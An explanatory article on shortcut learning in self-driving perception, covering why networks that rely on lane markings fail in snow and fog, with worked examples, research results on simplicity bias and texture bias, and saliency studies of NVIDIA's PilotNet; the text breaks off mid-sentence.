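# Shortcut learning in self-driving perception: why networks that rely on road markings fail in snow and fog

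## How a self-driving car learns to see the road, and what a shortcut is

A self-driving car finds the road using neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of values called weights. A common fault in these programs is shortcut learning, in which the network learns a rule that works on images like those it was trained on but fails when conditions change. In driving, the shortcut most often suspected is reliance on painted lane markings, which are bright, regular and easy to find. A network that relies on them alone can lose the road when snow covers them or fog fades them, even if other cues to the road's position remain visible.

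In *SnowyLane*, Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025) built country roads with painted lines and green verges in a driving simulator, and trained SCNN, a lane-detecting network, on summer images alone. The network scored 0.92 on other summer images, where 1 would mean placing every lane point within five pixels of its true position. The score fell to 0.56 in light snow, which whitened the verges and wetted the tarmac, and to 0.04 under full snow cover.

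A human driver on the same road slows down and looks for other cues, such as the kerb, tyre ruts and the cars ahead. One driving instructor, in SlashGear's *Where Should You Drive When Snow Hides The Road Lines?*, says the tracks of other vehicles often give more grip, so following them may be safer than keeping to the normal lane position.

The light-snow score is odd because the lines were still visible in those images. SCNN had learned in summer to depend on more than the presence of paint. It may have needed the contrast between white lines and dry, dark tarmac, or the green on either side of the road, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

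### What the network has to deliver

Perception is the part of a self-driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the car's surroundings. A lane detector returns the lines that bound each lane. An object detector draws boxes around cars and pedestrians, and a segmentation network gives every pixel a label such as road, pavement or sky. Some systems also draw a small map of the road as seen from above. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), from Chalmers University of Technology and the company Zenseact, describes two forms this map can take. One is a grid in which each cell is labelled as, for example, empty, lane marking or road edge. The other is a set of point chains, one for each lane divider, road boundary and pedestrian crossing. Other software then predicts what the surrounding traffic will do and plans a path.

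End-to-end driving puts this whole chain into one trained network, which goes from sensor input to a planned path or a steering command. In an early example, *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) trained a three-layer network on simulated road images to turn a camera picture and a laser range reading directly into a steering direction. The network could follow real roads under certain conditions, and its internal representation of the road differed dramatically depending on the conditions of its training. Newer end-to-end models often still have separate stages inside the network. For example, VAD, the driving model that *CausalVAD* (2026) sets out to repair, handles perception, prediction and planning in succession.

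Shortcuts are harder to spot in end-to-end models than in lane detectors because the two are scored on different outputs. A lane detector has to produce the lane lines, which anyone can check by laying them over the picture. Benchmarks for end-to-end models generally score the planned path, and a network can plan a decent path from the wrong cues. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that models have reached competitive driving scores using only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions, with no view of the road. How well such models score depends on the benchmark. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) ran a sensor-free model of this kind on NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark made from recorded drives. It scored 64.9 out of 100, which is surprisingly high for a model without sensors but well behind three models with sensors, which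 scored between 80.7 and 93.1.

### Training, and why the usual test misses the problem

Training needs labelled examples, that is, images for which a person or a simulator has already supplied the right answer. The network starts from random weights and produces an output for each image. A loss function turns the gap between output and label into a number, and an optimiser adjusts the weights so that the number shrinks. For N examples with inputs x₁ … x_N and labels y₁ … y_N, training looks for weights w that minimise the average loss

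L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ loss(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f_w(xᵢ) is the network's output for image i. At each step the optimiser computes how L would change with each weight and moves all of them a little way downhill: w ← w − η∇L(w), with η, the learning rate, setting the size of the step.

The formula contains no term for how the network arrives at its answer, so finding a lane from the kerb counts the same as finding it from the paint. L is also an average, so failures on a rare kind of image can have little effect on it. If one training image in a hundred shows a snow-covered road, a network that fails on all of those and gets everything else right has an error rate of 1 per cent, which most developers would consider very good.

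Developers test their networks on images that were not used in training, usually by collecting one large set, shuffling it and putting some of it aside. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., meaning that the training and test images come from the same source by the same process. This test catches a network that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on a pattern running through the whole collection, because the test images share that pattern. If the paint is clean in all the training images, for example, it will be clean in all the test images too. In the example with one snowy image in a hundred, about 1 per cent of the test images will also show snow, so the network will score about 99 per cent and its failure in snow will go unnoticed.

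To expose such a rule, a test has to include a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the training data and those the network is tested in. Such a test is called out-of-distribution, or o.o.d. The shift can change how often each right answer occurs, as when a car trained on straight motorways moves to winding lanes. It can also change how the road looks when the right answer stays the same. Snow mostly has this second effect, since it changes the pixels that show the lane but not where the lane is.

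### Stars and moons

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the field's usual definition of a shortcut, which is a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails in harder tests, such as real-world conditions. The paper gives a toy example in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance drops to random guessing when the stars and moons are in other positions, because it had learned to classify them by location instead of shape.

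At least three rules solve the original task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. No i.i.d. test, meaning one with images drawn from the same distribution as the training images, can show which rule a network learned. The position rule fails when the shapes are moved, and the pixel-count rule when they are resized.

Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules as a set of nested boxes. The outermost holds every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer star whenever the picture contains a white pixel", which fails even in training because moons have white pixels as well. Inside it lie the rules that fit the training set. Some of these fail on a similar test set, and that failure is overfitting. The next box holds the rules that pass the similar test too, and shortcuts live here, together with the rule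 that the designers wanted. Only the intended rule, in the innermost box, goes on working under new conditions. They concede that which rule counts as intended is in the eye of the beholder. People would sort stars from moons by shape, but the training pictures contain nothing to say so. In an essay for general readers, The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, three of the same researchers draw the consequence: position and shape are both valid solutions to the task as set, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. (Training does have preferences of its own, for simple rules over complex ones, but they need not match ours.)

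The toy network was fully connected, so it had separate weights for each position in the picture. A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. The shortcuts a network can take therefore depend on its design as well as its data.

Position is also a shortcut in real driving data, on a larger scale. Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1 lie within four metres of a training scene. They re-split the data so that training and test areas no longer overlapped, then compared models trained on the old and new splits, using scenes that neither had trained on. The three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when they could not have seen the place before, while the sensor-free model scored 1.5 points lower. For DiffusionDrive, which lost the most, the gap was 6.9 points at places where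 a training drive from the old split had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained on the old split also drew stretches of road that no camera could see.

Mapping networks are affected more. On nuScenes, another standard collection, *Localization Is All You Evaluate* reports that the best camera-based model fell from 72.7 to 26.2 in mean average precision (a score out of 100 for finding the right map elements in the right place) when the test streets were new to it. A memorised street map would normally be called overfitting, but it counts as a shortcut here because the original test reused the training streets, so the model passed. Whether a learned rule counts as overfitting or as a shortcut therefore depends on how well the test was chosen.

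Researchers disagree somewhat about how much memorising places matters for planning. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and saw no drop for one leading model, on a benchmark that partly uses artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues ran the same test with two other models on recorded scenes and found a loss of about 11 points in Pittsburgh, compared with 3.3 for the sensor-free model. They leave open whether the loss also occurs in re-rendered scenes. The evidence that models memorise places looks strong for recorded scenes.

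### True cues and false ones

The word "shortcut" suggests a cue unrelated to the right answer, and many of the famous cases are like that. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays. It had in fact learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token on the image, and how common pneumonia was there. *CausalVAD* gives the example of a model trained on data in which other cars brake mostly at intersections. The model may learn to slow down at intersections even when the light is green and there is no cross traffic, so it has no reason to brake.

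Road markings are there to define the lanes, so a network should follow them on a clear day, but it should not rely on them alone.

Some definitions of shortcut learning exclude this case. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes it as reliance on "predictive but non-causal cues", but lane paint is hardly non-causal. Other definitions depend only on whether a feature is stable. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), a feature is "core" if its distribution for a given right answer is the same in training and testing, and "spurious" if that distribution changes. By this standard, snow makes lane paint spurious because the same lane now appears without visible lines, even though the paint underneath still marks it correctly. The 2020 definition is more useful here because it concerns the rule and applies whether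 the cue is true or false. One of its authors' examples is over-reliance on a true cue: when shown a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, standard networks answer "elephant". That texture is a real property of elephants, but the networks wrongly treated it as the whole definition.

This kind of over-reliance appeared early in self-driving research. O'Sullivan, Langford and colleagues wrote in *FeatureBoost* that Pomerleau's steering networks typically learned to detect only the left and right edges of the road, ignoring centre lines, signs and other traffic. That worked until a passing vehicle hid an edge, or the car came to a bridge or tunnel where the usual edges were missing. Human drivers, they observed, switch between features as these come in and out of view. These networks relied on road edges and ignored painted lines, the reverse of the snow example, so either cue can become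 a shortcut. As a remedy, O'Sullivan and colleagues wanted a set of rules such that, whichever k of the input features are corrupted, at least one rule still gives good answers.

The distinction affects how to fix the fault. A network that diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital token should stop using the token, but a driving network that stopped using lane markings would perform worse on most roads on most days.

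### Unused evidence and missing evidence

Bad weather can make a camera-based network fail in two ways, which look much the same to a passenger. The image may contain the evidence the network needs, but the network does not use it. Alternatively, thick fog or slush on the lens may keep that evidence from reaching the camera, in which case retraining will not help.

Retraining can sometimes tell these apart. When Gamerdinger and colleagues trained SCNN on snowy images, its score in heavy snow rose from 0.04 to 0.75, although the snow hid both the lines and the tarmac. Something else in the images must have indicated where the lane was. But the retrained network scored only 0.28 when the researchers measured positions in three dimensions rather than in the image. The simulated roads also all had two lanes of the same fixed width, so a network could do well by predicting the usual layout. A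 different detector, UFLD, still scored 0.62 in heavy snow after training only on summer images, which the researchers attribute to the unvarying layout. That looks like another shortcut, which works in snow but would presumably fail on a three-lane road.

Roadside posts are a clearer example. German rural roads have white posts half a metre outside the edge line, and a car can work out the lanes from them. Two camera-based object detectors, trained on summer images to find these posts, found none in the snow, even though the posts were in the pictures. Gamerdinger and colleagues explain that a white post does not stand out against a white background. Yet after training on winter images, the same two detectors led to three-dimensional lane accuracies of 0.73 and 0.74 in heavy snow.

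If any network or person can recover the lane from an image, the image contained the evidence needed to do so. Failure doesn't prove that the evidence is missing, because perhaps nobody has trained the right network yet. One sensor can also pick up evidence on the road better than another. *UAV-based Intelligent Information Systems on Winter Road Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports scans of Finnish roads made in October and again in January with lidar, which measures distance by laser. By January, snow covered some or all of the markings, but the snowbanks at the sides stood out in the laser data and showed the width of the road. The paper suggests that a car could use this width and the number of lanes to estimate where each lane runs.

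## Why training settles on the easiest cue

When snow hides the road markings, the kerb and roadside posts may still be visible, but a network trained on clear roads can fail to use them. This can happen even when those cues are reliable and distinct enough for the network to learn. A model with just two weights and two perfect cues ends up depending almost entirely on the stronger cue, and the calculation is short enough to follow by hand.

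### Two cues and two weights

Suppose a model has to report on which side of the car the lane centre lies. The label y is +1 for left and −1 for right. From each image the model receives a marking cue x₁ = 4y and a road-edge cue x₂ = y. Either cue alone gives the right answer every time. The marking cue is simply four times as strong, as a white line on dark tarmac might produce a larger signal than a grey kerb. (The numbers are invented.)

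The model computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "left" if f is positive. The margin, m = yf, is positive when the answer is right and grows as the model becomes more confident of it. Training starts from w₁ = w₂ = 0 and minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which is the two-class form of the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. Each step of gradient descent then comes to

w₁ ← w₁ + 4ηs and w₂ ← w₂ + ηs, with s = 1/(1 + e^m).

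Here η is the learning rate, and s, the learning signal, is the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong answer. The value of s starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows.

Each training step adds four times as much to w₁, the weight on the stronger cue, as to w₂, the weight on the weaker one, so w₁ = 4w₂ throughout training. The margin is 4w₁ + w₂ = 16w₂ + w₂, so the stronger cue contributes 16 times as much to it as the weaker cue. The ratio is 16 because a cue's strength affects how fast its weight grows and also multiplies that weight in the margin.

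At a margin of 5, the weights w₁ and w₂ are about 1.18 and 0.29. The model assigns the right answer a probability of 99.3 per cent, and the learning signal has fallen to about 0.007, so each further step changes the weights very little. Training for longer doesn't rebalance them, because every later step changes them in the same proportions.

The edge cue's weight is low partly because the cue is weak, but mostly because the marking cue is present. If the marking cue had been missing from the start, the same number of small steps would have brought w₂ to about 2.07, seven times its actual value.

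If snow covers the paint and the marking input carries only random noise with a standard deviation of 1, a quarter of the cue's former strength, the model is right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It multiplies the noise by 1.18, and the result is often large enough to outweigh the edge cue's contribution of 0.29. The edge cue is undamaged and would give 100 per cent accuracy on its own. The model would also be right every time if snow set the marking input to exactly zero, though with a confidence of only 57 per cent. The errors therefore come from stray patterns in the marking input.

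### Gradient starvation

Once a network classifies an example correctly from one feature, that example contributes little to the gradient, so features the network would have learned more slowly get too little signal to develop. This effect is called gradient starvation. The name comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features starve rarer ones of gradient. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a fuller theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

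One demonstration used two classes of points in a plane. In the first arrangement, no straight line could separate the classes, and a two-layer network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. After a slight shift of the points, a straight line could just separate them. The network then used only the horizontal axis, although this put its boundary very close to the data. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, and neither did several standard regularisers, a different optimiser or a different architecture.

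Formally, feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j, or dz*ⱼ/d(sᵢ²) < 0, where s is a feature's strength in the data and z* is the response at the end of training. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that when two coupled features differ in strength, the stronger starves the weaker. The proof covers two-class problems and very wide networks, which behave almost as if they were linear in their weights. It also defines features as independent directions in the data, so two cues that always occur together, like the paint and the edge above, would count as one feature. The pattern still appears in that example. With a marking cue of strength 1, the edge cue would supply 2.5 of the margin of 5, and with a marking cue of strength 4 it supplies 0.29.

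Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature holds in the test data as well, ignoring the weaker ones protects the network from overfitting to them, as the same paper points out. The trouble in driving is that paint is dominant for most of the year and then disappears. (The paper's own remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs and belongs with the other penalties discussed later.)

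In the worked example, both cues are always right during training, so relying on the paint causes no errors until it snows. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, studied a harder case, in which one cue is always right and a shortcut, scaled up to be stronger, is right for only most of the training examples. Their model still depended more on the shortcut and memorised the exceptions. Its training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so incomplete optimisation doesn't explain the result. The researchers attribute it to the known tendency of this kind of training to favour the classifier with the largest margin relative to the size of its weights. A strong cue gives more margin per unit of weight, even when it is sometimes wrong.

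A strong cue can outweigh a more reliable one even if it is often wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this in a linear model much like the one above. A shortcut of strength βₛ that agrees with the label in a fraction α of the examples outweighs a reliable cue of strength β_c when βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c. With strengths of 4 and 1, the marking cue would outweigh the reliable one if it were right in more than 62.5 per cent of images. In experiments on artificial data, the model's behaviour changed where the formula predicted.

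The cue a network learns also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns different features at more even rates. The images were handwritten digits, with one added pixel that indicated the correct label. While the pixel was faint, SGD did better because the digit was the dominant cue and training concentrated on it. As the pixel grew brighter, networks trained with SGD relied on it instead, and Muon did better. Changing the optimiser may therefore help or harm a driving network, depending on which cue dominates its data.

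### A hundred per cent from the digit, nothing from the truck

Simplicity bias is the more general tendency of trained networks to use simple cues before complex ones, or instead of them. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested the extent of this bias by building datasets in which they knew exactly how simple each cue was. They defined a cue's complexity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that cue alone. The simplest cue is above zero for one class and below zero for the other, so the boundary needs only one piece. In a "5-slab" cue, the classes alternate across five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

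One dataset had 50 inputs, each enough on its own to classify every example correctly. One was a simple cue, which separated the classes with a single cut, and the other 49 were complex 5-slab cues, whose values fell into five bands that alternated between the classes. To find out which cues a trained network used, the researchers shuffled the values of some cues among the test examples and left everything else in place. Shuffling the simple cue lowered the network's ranking score from 1 to 0.5, which is chance, while shuffling all the complex cues together changed nothing. The result was the same with 249 complex cues and one simple cue. When the researchers removed the simple cue from the training data, the same kinds of network learned the complex cues and reached 100 per cent accuracy, so they had enough capacity and examples to learn them.

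In the image version of the experiment, which is closer to driving, each picture had a handwritten digit in the top half and a small photograph in the bottom half, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100 per cent accuracy using the digit alone, and shuffling the photographs had no effect on their output. Yet the photographs were informative enough for one of the four, GoogLeNet, to score 95.4 per cent when given only those.

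Shah and colleagues then weakened the simple cue so that it allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy, while each complex cue allowed 100. The networks still relied on the simple cue and scored about 95 per cent, so they lost accuracy even on ordinary test data, with no change of conditions. Averaging several networks did not fix the problem, nor did adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately disturbed inputs. The bias also made confidence misleading, because a network that ignores a cue reports the same confidence when that cue indicates a different answer.

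These are extreme results from artificial data, which researchers chose partly for convenience. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that earlier work used semi-synthetic images because nobody had a general definition of a feature, and features are easier to identify in such images. In a road scene, the cues overlap instead of occupying separate halves of the image, and most of them fail occasionally.

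Training images in which road markings mislead the network may be what gets it to learn a harder cue. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels, made up of a rule and a list of corrections for the cases it gets wrong. A complex rule takes more bits to state but needs fewer corrections, so it can give the shorter description once there are enough examples. Suppose that paint alone gives the wrong lane in one image in a hundred, and that a rule which also uses the road edge is always right but takes 10,000 more bits to write down. Corrections to the paint rule take about 0.08 bits per image, so the longer rule gives a shorter total description after roughly 124,000 images. If paint is visible and correct in every training image, the paint rule needs no corrections and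 always gives the shorter description, however large the dataset. The paper reports that networks followed the predicted sequence of rules on a semi-synthetic benchmark. It also describes cases in which more data does harm because complex but unreliable cues become worth learning.

### Predictivity and availability

So far, "easy" has meant either strong or simple. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that the word tends to blur. Predictivity is how often a cue indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. In the two-weight example, the cues are equally predictive, but the marking cue is four times as available.

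The researchers generated data with a core cue that was right 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut cue whose predictivity and availability they could set separately. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying it relative to the core cue. They could also make a cue harder to extract by passing it through layers of random transformations. They then measured how much the trained network relied on the shortcut and subtracted the reliance of a statistically optimal classifier, because some use of a shortcut is sensible when it carries real information.

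When two cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the other cue. This bias was stronger in deep networks than in shallow ones and almost absent in linear models. A theorem in the paper confirms that, under its assumptions, availability affects which cue a network relies on if it uses the common ReLU activation, but not if it is linear.

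That seems to contradict the worked example, in which a linear model is heavily biased. The results probably differ because Hermann's cues sometimes disagree. A linear model that relies too much on the amplified cue then keeps making mistakes, and training on those mistakes corrects its weights. In the worked example the cues always agree, so no image leads to a correction. A training set in which paint and road edge occasionally point to different answers could therefore be enough to remove the bias from a linear model, though a deep network would probably keep some of it.

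Hermann and colleagues also tested availability in pictures. They drew a circle and a square, each with a colour that hinted at the label, and found that ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. They then used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The more often the background matched the bird in training, the worse the network did on mismatched pictures, and its performance fell much more steeply than an optimal classifier's. Shrinking the background or removing its colour helped the network recognise the birds.

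Lane markings have high contrast, but they cover far fewer pixels than the tarmac and the verges. Judged by area, the most available cue on a summer road may be the border between grey tarmac and green verge rather than the paint. This is only a guess, but it would fit SCNN's drop in performance in light snow, which left the lines visible.

A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the label are harder to separate in practice than in theory. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rose as the correlation increased.

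### Texture against shape

The best-known evidence of an easy cue in real photographs concerns texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to make 1,280 pictures, each with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as the cat with elephant skin. They showed the pictures to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22.1 per cent of the time, and the other three ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 per cent.

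To test whether the network or its training data was at fault, the researchers redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer indicates the category. A ResNet-50 trained on it chose shape over texture 81 per cent of the time, which showed that the architecture could learn shape. The researchers also tested a modified network that could only see patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the shape of most objects. Its top five answers included the right category for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 10 per cent of the stylised ones. Small patches held enough information about ordinary pictures for a network to score well in training without learning shape.

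Training on ordinary and stylised pictures together lowered the network's error on 13 of 15 kinds of image corruption, including snow, frost and fog, none of which had appeared in training. The overall corruption score, where lower is better, fell from 76.7 to 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that rain and snow easily disturb local texture while an object's shape stays fairly stable. However, the network trained only on stylised pictures, and so pushed to rely on shape, got 60.2 per cent of ordinary ImageNet right, against 76.1 per cent for the standard one.

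Researchers have since heavily revised the claim about texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time instead of setting them against each other. They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, and that modern training methods and architectures reduce this reliance considerably. Networks for medical images instead relied on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images relied on texture.

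Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticised the conflict test in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Style transfer gives no control over how much of each cue survives, and in many of the pictures even people cannot recognise one of the two. The score is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. When networks could answer with any ImageNet category instead of a short list, they identified the shape in only 4 per cent of the old pictures and the texture in 21 per cent. Kim and colleagues made a new set of 6,000 pictures with cleaner cues, on which ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures, where 0.5 means no preference.

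The criticism looks sound, so quoting the 22 per cent as a plain fact about how these networks process images would be misleading. It matters less for the Stylized-ImageNet experiment, which changed the training data and measured the effect on accuracy. Relying on local shape would also be little help on a snowy road, where the network may have to follow a snowbank across the whole image.

### Large pretrained models

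Most of the networks above were trained on a single labelled dataset. Newer vision systems often start from a large model already trained on hundreds of millions of images or more, and those models seem to have little texture bias left. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and three of DINOv2, which learns from pictures without any labels. All six relied more on shape than on texture, by a statistically significant margin. In both families, the models that were more sensitive to shape and to texture also classified ImageNet more accurately, which suggests that using more cues is associated with better performance.

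*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds that standard vision encoders favour texture, and that adding guidance from language during training moves them markedly towards shape. It tested them on pictures that put one object's texture on another's shape. Kim and colleagues criticise this kind of test, so the difference between the two kinds of training is more trustworthy than the score for either. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compared supervised and self-supervised transformers, and also found that the training method significantly changed how much a model relied on features that do not belong to the object.

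A model that avoids one shortcut may still rely on others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, and found that even the best frequently relied on misleading correlations. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped with kinds of correlation that were not in those examples, but it lowered the models' overall performance. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the leading models of early 2025 were well below people at recognising abstract shapes. The models did much better when a shape resembled a familiar object, while human participants did not need that resemblance. Both studies predate the current generation of models, which may do better. A driving system built on a large pretrained model probably starts with a richer set of cues than SCNN had, but its makers would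 still have to check which of them it uses.

### Cues that the network has learned but hardly uses

The experiments of Shah and colleagues do not show whether the network never learned to recognise trucks or recognises them but does not use the result. The difference matters a great deal for fixing the network.

In a typical image classifier, a series of layers turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a last layer multiplies them by weights to produce an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, examined the features separately from the answers. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which background and bird always matched. On test pictures where the two could conflict, its accuracy was 38.4 per cent for the combination of bird and background it handled worst. When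 they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94 per cent, almost as good as a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background features outweighed the bird features in its answers when the two conflicted.

One repair keeps the feature layers unchanged and trains a new last layer on a small set of examples in which all the groups are equally common. On standard Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the training pictures, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs a group label for every training image, reached 91.4 per cent. Average accuracy under the repair fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, because the background had been a useful clue in the common cases.

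This network was trained on ImageNet before Waterbirds, so it may have already learned about birds. The researchers therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When the easy top half matched the label in 95 or 99 per cent of the training examples, a new last layer could recover the harder bottom half almost perfectly. When the top half matched in every example, the result depended on how much harder the bottom half was. Harder digits and items of clothing were still recoverable, but cars and trucks were much less so.

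A repair of this kind would always succeed in the two-weight model, because the edge cue is given as an input. A real network has to build that cue in its earlier layers, and it might have built it badly or not at all. If a driving network's features include cues that still work in snow, briefly retraining the last layer on a modest set of snowy images could be enough. Those images should probably be mixed with clear ones so that the network still uses paint where it is visible. If the cues are missing, the feature layers have to be trained on snowy images too.

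There are reasons to expect the harder case, in which the useful cue is missing from the last layer's input, fairly often. Retraining only the last layer on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape score from 21.4 to 34 per cent, while training the entire network on it gave 81.4. Kim and colleagues' objections to this score apply here too, but they are unlikely to explain so large a gap. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that the shortcut is spread across layers, with earlier ones tending to pick up the misleading feature and later ones tending to lose the useful one. A cue present halfway through the network may therefore be gone before the last layer can use it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls it a tenuous assumption that networks learn both kinds of feature and merely weight them badly. *From the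 Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) identifies no existing generic solution to simplicity bias, though it proposes one and reports success on a difficult artificial test.

None of these experiments used a lane detector, but the method also works for one. A developer can freeze a trained driving network, fit a simple new output layer to its features using snowy images with known lane positions, and test it on other snowy roads. If the new layer finds the lane, the network's features already contained the cue, but its original output layer gave it too little weight. A failure is harder to interpret, because the cue may be missing from the features or present in a form that a simple layer cannot extract.

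## How researchers find out what a driving network relies on

A driving network outputs a steering angle or lane lines, but not which parts of the image it used to produce them. Researchers have three main ways to find out. They can compute a saliency map, which marks the pixels that seem to influence the output most. They can remove or move a cue and measure how much the output changes. They can also train a simpler network that is easier to interpret on the same task, then check whether the cues it uses also affect the original network's output. Changing a cue is the most direct way to measure reliance, but it is hard to change one thing in a street scene without changing anything else.

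### Saliency maps and PilotNet

PilotNet, an experimental network from the chip maker NVIDIA, steers a car using one front camera. NVIDIA trained it on pictures of the road paired with human drivers' steering, so no engineer programmed it to find lane lines. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) computed saliency maps to see which parts of the picture PilotNet used.

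Each of PilotNet's five convolutional layers produces a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that are high where the input matches a filter's pattern. The method averages the maps within each layer. It enlarges the top layer's average, which is small and coarse, to the size of the layer below and multiplies it by that layer's average. It repeats this with each lower layer until the result is as large as the original picture. A pixel gets a high value only if every layer responded strongly there.

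On a marked street, the map highlighted the lane lines and the bottoms of other cars but not a crosswalk line that ran nearly straight across the car's path. It highlighted parked cars on a street without markings and the grass at the edge of a third road. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) add a map from a snow-covered road in New Jersey in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, and judge that PilotNet did "a credible job" there. PilotNet therefore seems to use painted markings where there are any and other edges otherwise, but the evidence is a handful of chosen examples.

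However, the calculation of these maps leaves out the three layers that follow PilotNet's convolutional layers and turn the features into a steering command. The map therefore shows where the filters respond strongly, even if those responses have no effect on the steering. Similarly, the strengths of the two cues in the earlier worked example would not reveal the weights on them. Gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM do take the output into account, but a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes.

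### Moving the salient pixels

Bojarski and colleagues therefore checked the maps with a second test. They selected every pixel above a threshold on the map, widened the selected regions by 30 pixels, and shifted them sideways while the rest of the picture stayed in place. Then they shifted only the background. Across 200 images, shifting the selected regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, by almost as much as shifting the whole picture. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

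This is good evidence that the maps highlight regions that matter for steering, but it does not show how much the markings matter. The researchers moved lane lines, parked cars and grass verges together, so a network that relied only on the markings could produce the same result as one that relied only on the verge. The 30-pixel margin may also be a problem, because early versions of PilotNet received a picture of only 209 by 65 pixels. If the researchers widened the regions at that scale, moving a single thin line would move a strip more than a quarter as wide as the picture.

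NVIDIA's team discovered a likely cue by accident. Before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, the team tuned PilotNet with drives recorded on the demonstration course during unusually rainy weather. PilotNet drove worse when the sun came out. Then the fencing and banners around the course changed, and the car failed to stay in its lanes. Retraining with different lighting and different objects around the edge of the course fixed both problems. PilotNet had apparently learned to use the fences and banners as cues.

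### A shortcut that raised the test score

In mid-2019, PilotNet's scores in NVIDIA's simulator kept rising while its driving on real roads became less stable. The simulator replays recorded video. When the simulated car leaves the recorded path, the simulator distorts each frame to approximate the view from the new position. The calculation assumes a flat world, so lampposts and other upright objects come out bent. The network had learned to steer in whatever direction reduced the distortion, which took the car back to the human driver's path. The first clue was that networks trained only to stay in their lane changed lanes perfectly in the simulator wherever the human driver had.

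To measure this, the team recorded the same route on a New Jersey highway twice, with the driver near the left edge of the lane the first time and near the right edge the second. A network that steers by the road should take up the same position in the lane in both simulations. Their score for reliance on the distortion is

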